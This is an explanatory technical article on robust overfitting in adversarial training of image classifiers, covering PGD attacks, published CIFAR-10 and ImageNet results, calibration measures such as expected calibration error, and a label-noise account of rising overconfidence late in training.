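# Robust overfitting and rising overconfidence in adversarial training

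## Adversarial training and the late fall in robust accuracy

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. The change can be too small for a person to notice. During training, an attack algorithm repeatedly alters the training images to fool the current model, and the model learns to label the altered images correctly. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), adversarial training remains one of the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.

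The method has a well-documented fault. In a typical run, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Over the same period, the model assigns increasingly high probabilities to its answers on those training images.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

A classifier for ten classes turns each image into ten numbers, the logits, one for each class. A larger logit favours its class, but logits have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z(k) is the logit of class k, its probability is

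p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)).

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training usually measures how bad a prediction is with the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when p(y) is close to one, and it grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero.

If a model gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. If the prediction is right, the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02, but if the second class is correct, the loss rises from 2.2 to 4.0. So once a model classifies its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues pointed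 out for ordinary training in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). On new images that the model gets wrong, the same change increases the loss.

### The min-max objective and one step of the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], with every entry of δᵢ between −ε and ε.

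Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ its label, L the cross-entropy loss and δᵢ the perturbation, or change to the image. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small colour photographs, in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the standard limit ε of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps. This is called an ℓ∞ limit because it restricts the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

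Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation within the limit and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

The gradient ∇L gives, for every colour value, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. Clipping is the projection step, which brings any value outside the limit back to it. For example, if a perturbation has already raised a colour value by 7/255, the step is 2/255 and the gradient is positive, the update gives 9/255 and the projection cuts it to the limit of 8/255. For an ℓ2 limit, the projection shortens the whole perturbation until its length fits. Implementations also keep the altered image within the valid range of pixel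 values.

Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2/255 in training; many later experiments take 10, hence the name PGD-10. These steps produce a training adversary, which is a training image perturbed to attack the current model. The trainer computes the loss on this image, updates the weights as usual and then generates new attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) estimates that training with N attack steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training.

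PGD could miss much worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues looked for them by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other attacks using the same gradients will not do much better, though it cannot rule out rare, isolated exceptions. Their wide CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Its loss on adversarial training images fell steadily throughout training, which they took as a sign that the method was solving the intended problem, but this loss does not measure performance on attacked test images.

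### Robust overfitting

Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Deep networks overfit surprisingly little in ordinary training, and practitioners often train for as long as their computing resources allow. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. After a cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), the test cross-entropy, which measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, got steadily worse, even though test error fell from 29% to 27%.

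Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) offered a partial explanation in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that when a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear classifier keeps turning the boundary towards the widest margin long after the classifier stops making training errors. The boundary turns very slowly, and the validation loss may rise meanwhile. Their proof covers only linear models and a restricted deep case, so for real networks it is a suggestive analogy.

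In adversarial training, robust test accuracy can fall late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a common image network, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error, the share of attacked test images that the model misclassifies, reached its low of 43.2% shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

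While robust error rose, error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training. Someone watching only clean accuracy and training loss, which most training scripts print by default, would have thought the run was healthy.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three further datasets: SVHN (photographed house-number digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs).

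| Dataset | Limit on the perturbation | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) | Clean test error, best checkpoint to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% to 11.0% |
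| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% to 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% to 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, size unclear | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% to 63.2% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs. The lowest figures come from single checkpoints that Rice and colleagues picked by their test error, which makes these figures slightly too low. This hardly matters for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, because the error rose by 8.2 points and varied by only about 0.4 points over the last five epochs. The 1.2-point rise on SVHN under the ℓ2 limit is much less convincing.

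The ImageNet rows show the largest rises in robust error but deserve the least weight. Rice and colleagues continued training released models instead of training their own from the start, and they had no record of how long the ℓ∞ model had already trained. That model's final robust error varied by almost 9 points between epochs. Clean error also rose steeply, so the ImageNet models were getting worse overall, unlike the CIFAR-10 models. The paper also gives the ℓ2 limit as 76/255 in one place, 128/255 in another and 3 in its description of the attack. The rows do show that continued training can ruin a robust ImageNet model, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a well-controlled run.

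Robust overfitting still appeared when Rice and colleagues replaced the sudden cut in the learning rate with gentler schedules. They tested these because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks right after the cut, which made the cut a likely cause. Using a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, they tried lowering the rate in small steps over 500 epochs, lowering it linearly, lowering it along a cosine curve, and raising it before lowering it. The gentler schedules gave smoother curves, but each had a worse best checkpoint than the abrupt schedule, which reached 46.7% robust error. Changing the abrupt schedule's rate after the drop from 0.01 to 0.006 reduced that error slightly, to 46.0%.

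The SVHN runs also suggest that a low learning rate matters more than lowering it. They started at a rate of 0.01, and robust test error began rising before the rate was first lowered. Under the ℓ2 limit, it began rising after the ninth epoch. A schedule can still avoid the overfitting by ending at the right time. With a less compute-intensive one-step attack and a learning rate that rose and then fell over 50 epochs, the final model was about as good as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Training for too many epochs brought the overfitting back, so the short schedule is in effect a form of early stopping (keeping an earlier model).

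Robust overfitting also occurs in larger networks. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network reduced the lowest robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, which still leaves a gap of 7 points. The effect also appears with TRADES, a popular variant of the standard objective that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Its robust error rose from a low of 45.0% to 50.6% at the end of training.

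Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues described in training with a single-step attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the model adapts only to that weak attack, so its accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. In robust overfitting, accuracy falls more slowly, on test images and under the same attack used in training, so running a stronger attack on the training images will not reveal it.

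### What newer experiments add

Recent replications show the same late fall in robust accuracy. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. They also varied the perturbation limit between 2/255 and 8/255. The decline was slight at the smallest limit and grew as the limit increased, so it was largest where robustness is most valuable.

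In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, test accuracy fell only slightly in the ordinary run, while robust test accuracy fell quickly in the adversarial run. They also tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest training images separately. Accuracy on the easy images did not change after the learning-rate drop, but accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall. The late progress on the training set therefore came largely from images the model had not yet learned.

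Such images recur across training runs. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18 models with six robust training methods and examined each at its peak. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images, about a tenth of the set. Larger networks had fewer such images, about 1,560 for the largest one tested.

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, does not eliminate robust overfitting. Muon, a newer optimiser, learned much faster than the usual choices in the early epochs, but *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports late robust overfitting in several of its runs. Changing the objective may help more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a bilevel version, in which the attacker and trainer optimise different functions, whose best and last checkpoints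 perform similarly. Its best checkpoint was only about as good as those of the older methods, so the benefit was that it avoided the late decline.

Adding training data has done the most to reduce robust overfitting. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added images generated by a diffusion model and reported that robust overfitting disappeared. Huang and colleagues call this arguably the most effective solution so far. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, plain adversarial training without synthetic images reached 55.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a stricter test that combines several attacks, while the best model with 50 million synthetic images reached 72.0%. The two models also differ in architecture, training length and an added loss term, so the images can't explain the whole 17-point gain. Robust accuracy still falls late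 in training for anyone who has only the original 50,000 images or lacks the computing power to train on millions more.

### Why confidence matters as well

Accuracy measures how often a model is right. Many users also need to know how far to trust a single answer, and for that they look at the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. It is overconfident on a set of inputs if its average confidence on them exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident if its average confidence is below its accuracy. The same model can be well calibrated on ordinary photographs and badly overconfident on attacked ones.

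Guo and colleagues gave two examples of decisions that depend on a model's confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle ahead, and an automated diagnosis system should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both work only if the model tends to have low confidence when it is wrong.

Suppose the operator of such a system keeps the final CIFAR-10 model of Rice and colleagues instead of the best one. It misclassifies about 514 of every 1,000 attacked images, rather than 432. The harm from the 82 extra mistakes depends on the model's confidence, which the error rate doesn't measure. If the extra mistakes came with low confidence, a person would review most of them and the harm would be modest. But if confidence has risen across the board, more of the mistakes pass the threshold without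 review, including some that a person would have reviewed with the earlier model.

In the ordinary training run that Guo and colleagues described, the model's probabilities got worse while its classifications improved, so a user who needed only the predicted class could accept the worse probabilities. Rice and colleagues, however, found that robust test loss and robust test error rose together late in adversarial training, so under attack the predicted classes got worse too.

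Whether adversarially trained models are worse calibrated than ordinary ones depends on which models are compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that within a small family of similar networks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.09 for adversarially trained models and 0.27 for ordinary ones. Across a broad and diverse set of models, however, adversarial training made calibration worse. For someone choosing between two checkpoints of one run, the useful comparison is between those checkpoints, on the same clean and attacked images.

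## Recording confidence and calibration during training

Clean accuracy and training loss can both improve during robust overfitting, so comparing two checkpoints of a run requires other measurements as well. The quantities below are worth recording every epoch, or every few epochs if compute is limited.

| Quantity | Images | Why record it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Attacked training and test images | Comparing the two curves reveals robust overfitting |
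| Robust loss | Attacked training and test images | It keeps changing on images that the model already gets wrong |
| Mean confidence on correct predictions | Clean and attacked test images | Low values mean that a person would have to review many correct answers |
| Mean confidence on wrong predictions | Clean and attacked test images | High values mean that mistakes will pass a confidence threshold |
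| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Clean and attacked test images | It measures the gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Adversarial certainty | Attacked training images | It measures how far apart the logits are on training adversaries |

### How to take the measurements

Recording the training figures takes almost no extra computation, because the trainer already computes an attacked version of every training image and the model's logits on it. But the weights change throughout an epoch, so an average over the epoch mixes the predictions of many slightly different models. A separate pass over a fixed sample of training images, with the weights frozen, gives a fairer comparison with the test set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) used 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images for the measurements in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*.

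The test figures need extra attacks, and running PGD-10 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes roughly a fifth of the computation of a training epoch with the same attack. A sample of 1,000 images takes a tenth of the computation of the full test set but gives noisier results. If the true robust accuracy is about 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the sample and 0.5 for the full set. The sample is good enough to show a decline of 8 points over a run, but not to rank neighbouring epochs. Anyone who also uses the log to choose a checkpoint needs separate images for that choice, and Stutz and colleagues set aside 500.

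Every measurement has to use adversarial images generated against the current model. Reusing stored images generated against a different network would save time, but it can miss robust overfitting completely. In *Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a ResNet-18's test accuracy under a direct 20-step PGD attack fell from 50.7% at its best checkpoint to 41.4% at the end of training, while its accuracy on images attacked through a ResNet-34 rose slightly, from 63.9% to 64.9%.

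The choice of attack also affects the recorded values. AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, and it does not try to maximise the cross-entropy, so Stutz and colleagues consider it unsuitable for estimating robust loss. It is also poorly suited to measuring confidence, since the wrong class may be only slightly more probable than the correct one when the attack stops. PGD, however, underestimates robust error because it misses some images that AutoAttack can break. For one of the models Stutz and colleagues tested, robust test error was 61.0% under PGD with 20 steps and 62.8% under AutoAttack. They took the loss from PGD and the error from AutoAttack. AutoAttack is slow, so a practical log can use PGD at each epoch and AutoAttack only at the few most important checkpoints.

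Confidence needs two curves, one for correct predictions and one for wrong ones, because a single average can hide whether confidence helps identify mistakes. Suppose a model is right on half of the attacked images and its mean confidence is 0.7. If its mean confidence is 0.9 on correct predictions and 0.5 on wrong ones, a threshold of 0.7 will catch most of the mistakes. If its confidence is about 0.7 on both, no threshold will separate them.

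### Why robust loss overfits more than robust error

Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60, 90 and 120. Robust test loss and robust test error both began to rise shortly after the first cut. Early stopping would have given a robust test error of 54.6%, compared with 62.8% for the final model. The loss rose more steeply than the error and reached about 4.

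The two curves separate because the error rate counts each mistake once, however bad it is. If the model gives an attacked image probability 0.3 for the true class and 0.4 for a wrong one, the image is already misclassified. If those probabilities later change to 0.01 and 0.97, the error rate stays the same, but the loss on that image rises from 1.2 to 4.6.

A loss of 4 is high for a ten-class problem. A model that gave every class a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, and would be wrong 90% of the time. The trained model had a much higher loss, even though it was wrong on only about 61% of images under the same kind of PGD attack used to measure the loss.

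Its mistakes must therefore have been very confident rejections of the true class. The average loss splits into two parts:

4 ≈ 0.61 × (mean loss on wrong predictions) + 0.39 × (mean loss on correct predictions).

When a prediction is correct, the true class has the highest of the ten probabilities, which is at least 0.1. The loss on correct predictions therefore lies between 0 and 2.3. Putting these limits into the equation gives a mean loss on wrong predictions between 5.1 and 6.6. This corresponds to a probability between about 0.001 and 0.006 on the true class, far below the 0.1 of a uniform guess. Using the AutoAttack error of 63% barely changes the result.

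This probability is a geometric mean, so a minority of images with very large losses could pull it down, and many of the mistakes may be less extreme. When the true class gets a tiny probability, the model could put nearly all of the rest on one of the nine wrong classes or spread it across several. The loss therefore can't replace a direct record of confidence on wrong predictions.

Stutz and colleagues trace most of the high loss to test images that the model misclassifies even without an attack. But they stress that robust overfitting also affects images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

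Lowering the robust loss may not improve robust accuracy. MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives misclassified images more weight, ended with a lower robust loss than plain adversarial training, but its final robust error was 61.0% compared with 62.8%, a difference that could easily be noise on 1,000 test images. Across all the models that Stutz and colleagues trained, differences in loss had little effect on the error when the loss was above about 2.3, while below 2.3 the two fell together. They explain that reducing a very high loss mainly makes the model less confident in its wrong answers. This helps people who rely on the model's confidence, but it does not correct the answers.

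### Expected calibration error

To compute the ECE, the trainer sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Larger bins count for more:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |conf(b) − acc(b)|.

N is the total number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, conf(b) is their mean confidence, and acc(b) is the fraction that are correct. The table shows the calculation for 100 invented predictions on attacked images.

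| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.175 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.255. Over all 100 predictions, mean confidence is 0.765 and accuracy is 0.51, and the difference is again 0.255. The two results agree because every bin is overconfident. In that case conf(b) − acc(b) is never negative, so the absolute value signs have no effect and the formula becomes

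ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · conf(b) − Σ_b (n_b / N) · acc(b) = mean confidence − accuracy.

If some bins are underconfident, the ECE is larger than mean confidence minus accuracy. Suppose 12 of the 20 predictions in the lowest bin were correct instead of 6. That bin would be underconfident by 0.20, and the ECE would rise to 0.275. But overall accuracy would be 0.57, so mean confidence would exceed it by only 0.195. Mean confidence can never exceed accuracy plus ECE. Because the ECE has no sign, a trainer should also record mean confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

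Small samples inflate the ECE, because chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. In a perfectly calibrated bin with 100 predictions at confidence 0.5, the measured accuracy typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 through chance alone. With 1,000 predictions, the typical gap is about 0.013. Some papers also define the ECE with an exponent, raising each gap to a power, averaging the results and taking the corresponding root. An exponent of 1 gives the formula above, and a larger one gives an equal or higher value. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they use the same exponent, similar bins and the same attack.

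A poor model can also have a low ECE. A model that assigns equal probability to each of ten balanced classes has a confidence of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.1, so its ECE is zero. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) warns that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%, as robust accuracy often is. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number after training, can also lower ECE without changing any predicted class. A log should therefore always show ECE next to robust accuracy.

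### How calibration changes during one run

Li and colleagues followed plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from epoch 80 to epoch 200. As training went on, the model became more confident in its correct and wrong predictions, on both clean and attacked test images. They concluded that the model from the middle of training was better calibrated than the later one.

*Soften to Defend* reports that adversarial training reduced overconfidence on clean images compared with standard training. On attacked images, however, the expected calibration error (ECE) climbed rapidly as training continued. Under PGD-10, the ECE was 0.18 at the best checkpoint and 0.43 at the final one. It rose even more under the Square attack, from 0.07 to 0.39. Square tries random changes to the image and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The model had not trained on this attack, yet the best checkpoint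 was close to calibrated under it, and the final one was almost as badly calibrated as under PGD. The rise is therefore unlikely to be specific to the training attack. The paper gives one value per checkpoint and no spread between runs, but sampling error on a test set of 10,000 images is far smaller than a rise of 0.25.

These figures allow a rough estimate of mean confidence. If every bin is overconfident, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

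| | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) | 0.507 | 0.414 |
| ECE (PGD-10) | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Estimated mean confidence | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Lowest possible mean confidence on wrong predictions | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The last row assumes a confidence of 1 on every correct prediction, which gives the lowest possible mean confidence on the wrong ones. At the final checkpoint, correct predictions can contribute at most 0.414 to the mean confidence of 0.844. The remaining 0.43 must come from the 58.6% of predictions that are wrong, so their mean confidence is at least 0.73.

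The estimate assumes that the ECE and the accuracy come from the same ResNet-18 or very similar ones, that the ECE uses an exponent of 1, and that accuracy under 20 attack steps is close to accuracy under 10. Ten steps make a slightly weaker attack, so the true accuracy and mean confidence are probably a little higher. If some bins were underconfident, mean confidence would be lower than the table shows. Underconfident bins are more likely at the best checkpoint, where the ECE is smaller, and would make the increase in confidence larger than estimated.

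Under these assumptions, the 0.25 rise in ECE comes from a fall of about 0.09 in robust accuracy and a rise of about 0.16 in mean confidence. More than a third of the increase would have happened even if confidence had not changed. A rising ECE curve alone therefore does not show that a model is becoming more confident.

### Adversarial certainty

ECE needs labels and a comparison with accuracy. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, proposed a measure that uses only the logits. The trainer attacks each image with the current model, computes the variance of the resulting logits and averages it over all images:

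AC = (1/n) Σᵢ Var(z(x′ᵢ)), where Var(z) = (1/K) Σₖ (zₖ − z̄)².

Here x′ᵢ is the attacked version of image i, z(x′ᵢ) is the vector of its K logits, one for each class, and z̄ is their mean. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 have a mean of 2.33 and a variance of about 1.56. Doubling the logits raises the model's confidence and quadruples the variance to about 6.22.

Adversarial certainty and confidence often rise together, but they are different quantities. Logits of 3, 0 and 0 have the same variance as logits of 3, 3 and 0, which is 2, but the model's confidence is 0.91 in the first case and 0.49 in the second, where two classes are tied. Adversarial certainty also has no upper limit and does not depend on whether the prediction is right, so a model that strongly favours the wrong class scores as high as one that strongly favours the right class.

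Zhang and colleagues compared the best and final checkpoints of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using 10-step PGD with the standard limit of 8/255. Adversarial certainty on training adversaries was higher at the final checkpoint. In their runs with a pre-activation ResNet-18, robust test accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 49.2% at the best checkpoint to 41.5% at the final one. They argue that overconfidence on training adversaries may cause this loss, and designed a training method that lowers adversarial certainty. The checkpoint comparison shows only that certainty was higher where robust test accuracy was lower.

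They also present heatmaps as evidence of overconfidence. Rows are true classes, columns are predicted classes, and each cell gives the share of attacked images in the row's class that the model assigned to the column's class. Predictions on attacked training images were concentrated on the true classes at the final checkpoint but more spread out at the best checkpoint, where the training and test heatmaps also looked more alike.

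These heatmaps are weak evidence about confidence because they show counts of predicted labels, not the probabilities assigned to them. A model that classified every attacked training image correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.4, would still produce a perfectly concentrated heatmap. The heatmaps do show robust overfitting, since the final model fits the attacked training images much better than the attacked test images.

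The same problem affects a second measure in the paper, "label-level variance", which Zhang and colleagues compute from the rows of the heatmap. If a model classifies half of the attacked images of one class correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine classes, label-level variance is about 0.13. If the model classifies all of those images correctly, the value is 0.30, even if its confidence has not changed. Of the three comparisons, only adversarial certainty uses the model's numerical outputs, so it is the one worth adding to a training log.

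### Robust models compared with standard models

Grabinski and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained models are less overconfident than standard ones, which seems to contradict the findings above. They collected 71 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared each with a model of the same architecture trained without attacks. On CIFAR-10, the standard models were highly confident in nearly all their predictions, including the wrong ones, while the robust models were less confident in general. Under PGD, the standard models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

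Grabinski and colleagues compared robust models with standard models, whereas Li and colleagues tracked one robust model during training. Both results can hold because a robust model can become much more overconfident during training and still be less overconfident under attack than a standard model. A standard network gets almost every image wrong under PGD, so its ECE is close to its mean confidence. If its mean confidence is 0.9, its ECE is about 0.9, roughly twice the robust model's ECE of 0.43 at the final checkpoint.

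The choice of checkpoints probably widens the difference. Stutz and colleagues note that the RobustBench models they examined were trained with early stopping. If most of the 71 models were too, the comparison largely leaves out the late phase of training, when confidence on attacked images rises.

The word "overconfidence" also means different things in the two cases. Grabinski and colleagues define it as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, without comparing it with accuracy. By their definition, even a perfectly calibrated model has an overconfidence of 0.8 if its confidence is always 0.8. They say that robust models are not always better calibrated than standard ones, especially on clean data, although robust models are consistently less overconfident in this narrower sense.

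Their average ECE figures for CIFAR-10 are much lower for robust models than for standard ones: 0.19 against 0.67 on clean images, 0.27 against 0.68 under PGD and 0.21 against 0.66 under Square. The figure of 0.67 is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of ECE. Standard CIFAR-10 networks typically classify more than 90% of clean images correctly, with a mean confidence above 0.9, so their ECE can't exceed 0.2 however the predictions are binned. The paper may use another exponent or weighting. Its direct measurements of confidence on wrong predictions are better evidence, although training data may explain part of that difference too, because some of the robust models were trained on extra images that their standard counterparts were not.

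The same experiments tested whether confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration. A model can be overconfident everywhere and still give its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers, and a higher threshold will then catch many of them. On clean images, robust and standard models separated the two about equally well, but under PGD only the robust models did so reliably. If uncertain cases will go to a person, this separation is worth checking at both the best and the final checkpoint, because a rise in ECE does not show whether confidence still separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

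The mixed results of *Beyond Accuracy* suggest that the calibration advantage of robust models on clean images is less general than it seemed. Adversarial training was associated with better calibration in a small family of three older ImageNet convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet). The result reversed in a broader comparison of 11 pairs of standard and adversarially trained models, which added newer convolutional networks and transformers. The average calibration error in that comparison was 0.0056 for the standard models and 0.0068 for the adversarially trained ones. These numbers combine ECE with a second calibration measure, so they are not on the same scale as ordinary ECE.

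The reversal is weak evidence that adversarial training harms calibration, because the difference was significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.2). Across all 326 models in the study, adversarial robustness and calibration error had no significant correlation. The earlier advantage therefore seems to depend on which architectures are compared. Someone training a robust model can't assume it will be well calibrated, even on clean images.

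## Finding out why the model becomes overconfident

The best-developed explanation starts with the training labels. Adversarial training alters an image but keeps its label. This is usually a hard label, which puts all probability on one class. The explanation runs as follows:

1. The attack moves the image towards other classes. A picture of a cat picks up faint patterns that the current model associates with dogs.
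2. The label stays the same. The model still has to learn that the altered picture is a cat with probability 1, even if the picture has become ambiguous.
3. To keep lowering the loss, the model pushes the label's probability towards 1. No general pattern justifies that for an ambiguous image, so the model has to memorise it.
4. Memorising helps only on the training images. On new attacked images the model makes more mistakes, and its larger logits make those mistakes more confident.

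The evidence that models memorise such labels is fairly good. It is much less certain how ambiguous attacked images really become.

### A two-class example

Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and a clean photograph certainly shows a cat. After the attack, 90 out of 100 people would call it a cat and 10 would call it a dog. The true label distribution of the attacked image is then (0.9, 0.1), but its hard label is still (1, 0). This is the two-class case of an example in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021).

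They measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in the two distributions. Here it is ½(|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1. If a training set contained many such pictures and someone drew each label from the true distribution, about 10% of the labels would be "dog". In the actual training set, all such pictures have the label "cat", so about 10% of these labels are wrong in this statistical sense, although no annotator made a mistake.

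The table shows what happens as the model raises its probability for "cat" on these pictures.

| Probability of "cat" | Training loss with the hard label | Expected loss under the true distribution | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.362 | −0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | +0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 | +0.10 |

The expected loss is lowest at 0.90, where the model is calibrated, but the training loss keeps falling past that point. Each further reduction in training loss makes the model more overconfident.

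However, in every row the model predicts "cat" and is right 90% of the time. The mismatch therefore explains overconfidence directly, but it explains a fall in accuracy only if memorising these labels also worsens predictions on other images.

### The formal argument

Dong, Liu and Shang define label noise as the share of training images whose assigned label differs from their true label, where the true label is a draw from the true distribution. They first prove that a mismatch between distributions implies label noise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

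label noise ≥ average total variation distance − √(log(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of training images. The last term allows for sampling error. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05 it is only about 0.006.

The next step is to show that an attack creates a mismatch. They assume an ideal classifier that outputs the true probabilities, and an attacker who moves the image a distance ε in the direction in which the probability of its label falls fastest. The probability then falls by roughly its slope times ε, with a correction for curvature. Combining the two results gives

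label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ) / 2N).

Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned labels on the clean images. L limits how fast the true probability can change as the image changes, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature within the perturbation limit. The factor (1 − q)/L appears because an image whose label has a true probability well below 1 must be some distance from any image whose class is certain. With enough curvature, the slope at the uncertain image can't be close to zero.

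According to the formula, label noise should increase with larger perturbations and more ambiguous photographs. Both predictions fit the experiments. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, robust overfitting grew as the perturbation limit increased from 2/255 to 8/255. Dong, Liu and Shang found that it also depends on data quality.

The formula does not show how much label noise CIFAR-10 contains, because the curvature and L are unknown for real photographs. It also does not guarantee any noise for an image whose class is certain, even though the cat in the two-class example was such an image. For these images q is 1, so the first term disappears and the lower bound is zero, which leaves noise possible but does not establish it.

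A second version of the theorem replaces the ideal classifier with a trained one. It requires the trained model's predictions to be close to the true distribution, which the proof establishes by averaging the labels of groups of nearby training images. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the sampling part of the error bound drops to 0.1 only if the groups contain about 1,800 images each. With one image per group, it exceeds 4, which makes the bound uninformative because a total variation distance can never exceed 1. Few photographs are close enough together to form large groups, so the theorem guarantees little for real image datasets.

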